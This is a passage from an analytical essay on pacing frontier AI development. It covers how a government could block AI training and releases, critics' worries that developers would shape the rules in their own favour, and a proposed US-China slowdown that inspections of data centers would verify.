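Fines work less well against a developer that hopes for a decisive lead, because it cannot pay more than it owns. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases, which would deny the developer the lead itself. In the earlier example, where the prize was worth 30 and the developer's future profits were worth 10, a secret program was worthwhile if its chance of success exceeded one third. If the government could stop half of the programs that would otherwise succeed, that threshold would rise to two thirds (own calculation).

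The US government has already blocked models without a law written for that purpose. The executive order of June 2026 disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). California and New York require leading developers to publish safety frameworks and evaluations of their models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. These state requirements make developers easier to observe but don't limit their pace.

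Critics suspect that the companies would shape any such law to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that some skeptics read the company's earlier warnings as a business strategy. The theory of collusion gives this suspicion a basis, because a rule that slows every company equally can preserve the leader's position, and firms that agree to hold back improvements may profit at their customers' expense. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

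He answers part of the objection by calling for a federal law that sets a minimum. States could go further, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a detailed and often critical commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day promise far too weak, a judgment that is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic is using it to hold back competitors. The danger of capture is a good reason to let a public agency set the pace and choose the evaluators, but a weaker argument against inspection, which is most useful when nobody trusts the companies.

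### Developers in other countries

An American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he wants stricter chip export controls to protect it. He rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as competition with China allowed.

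The disagreement is largely about how much time safety research needs. A wait of two or three months might fit within the American lead, but several years would not. A longer slowdown would require an agreement between the two governments. No court could enforce it, so each government would have to comply because the other could detect a breach and respond. In September 2026 they took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't let either side check what the other is training. That would require inspectors or monitoring devices in each other's data centers, which both governments would have to accept before either could safely slow down for long.
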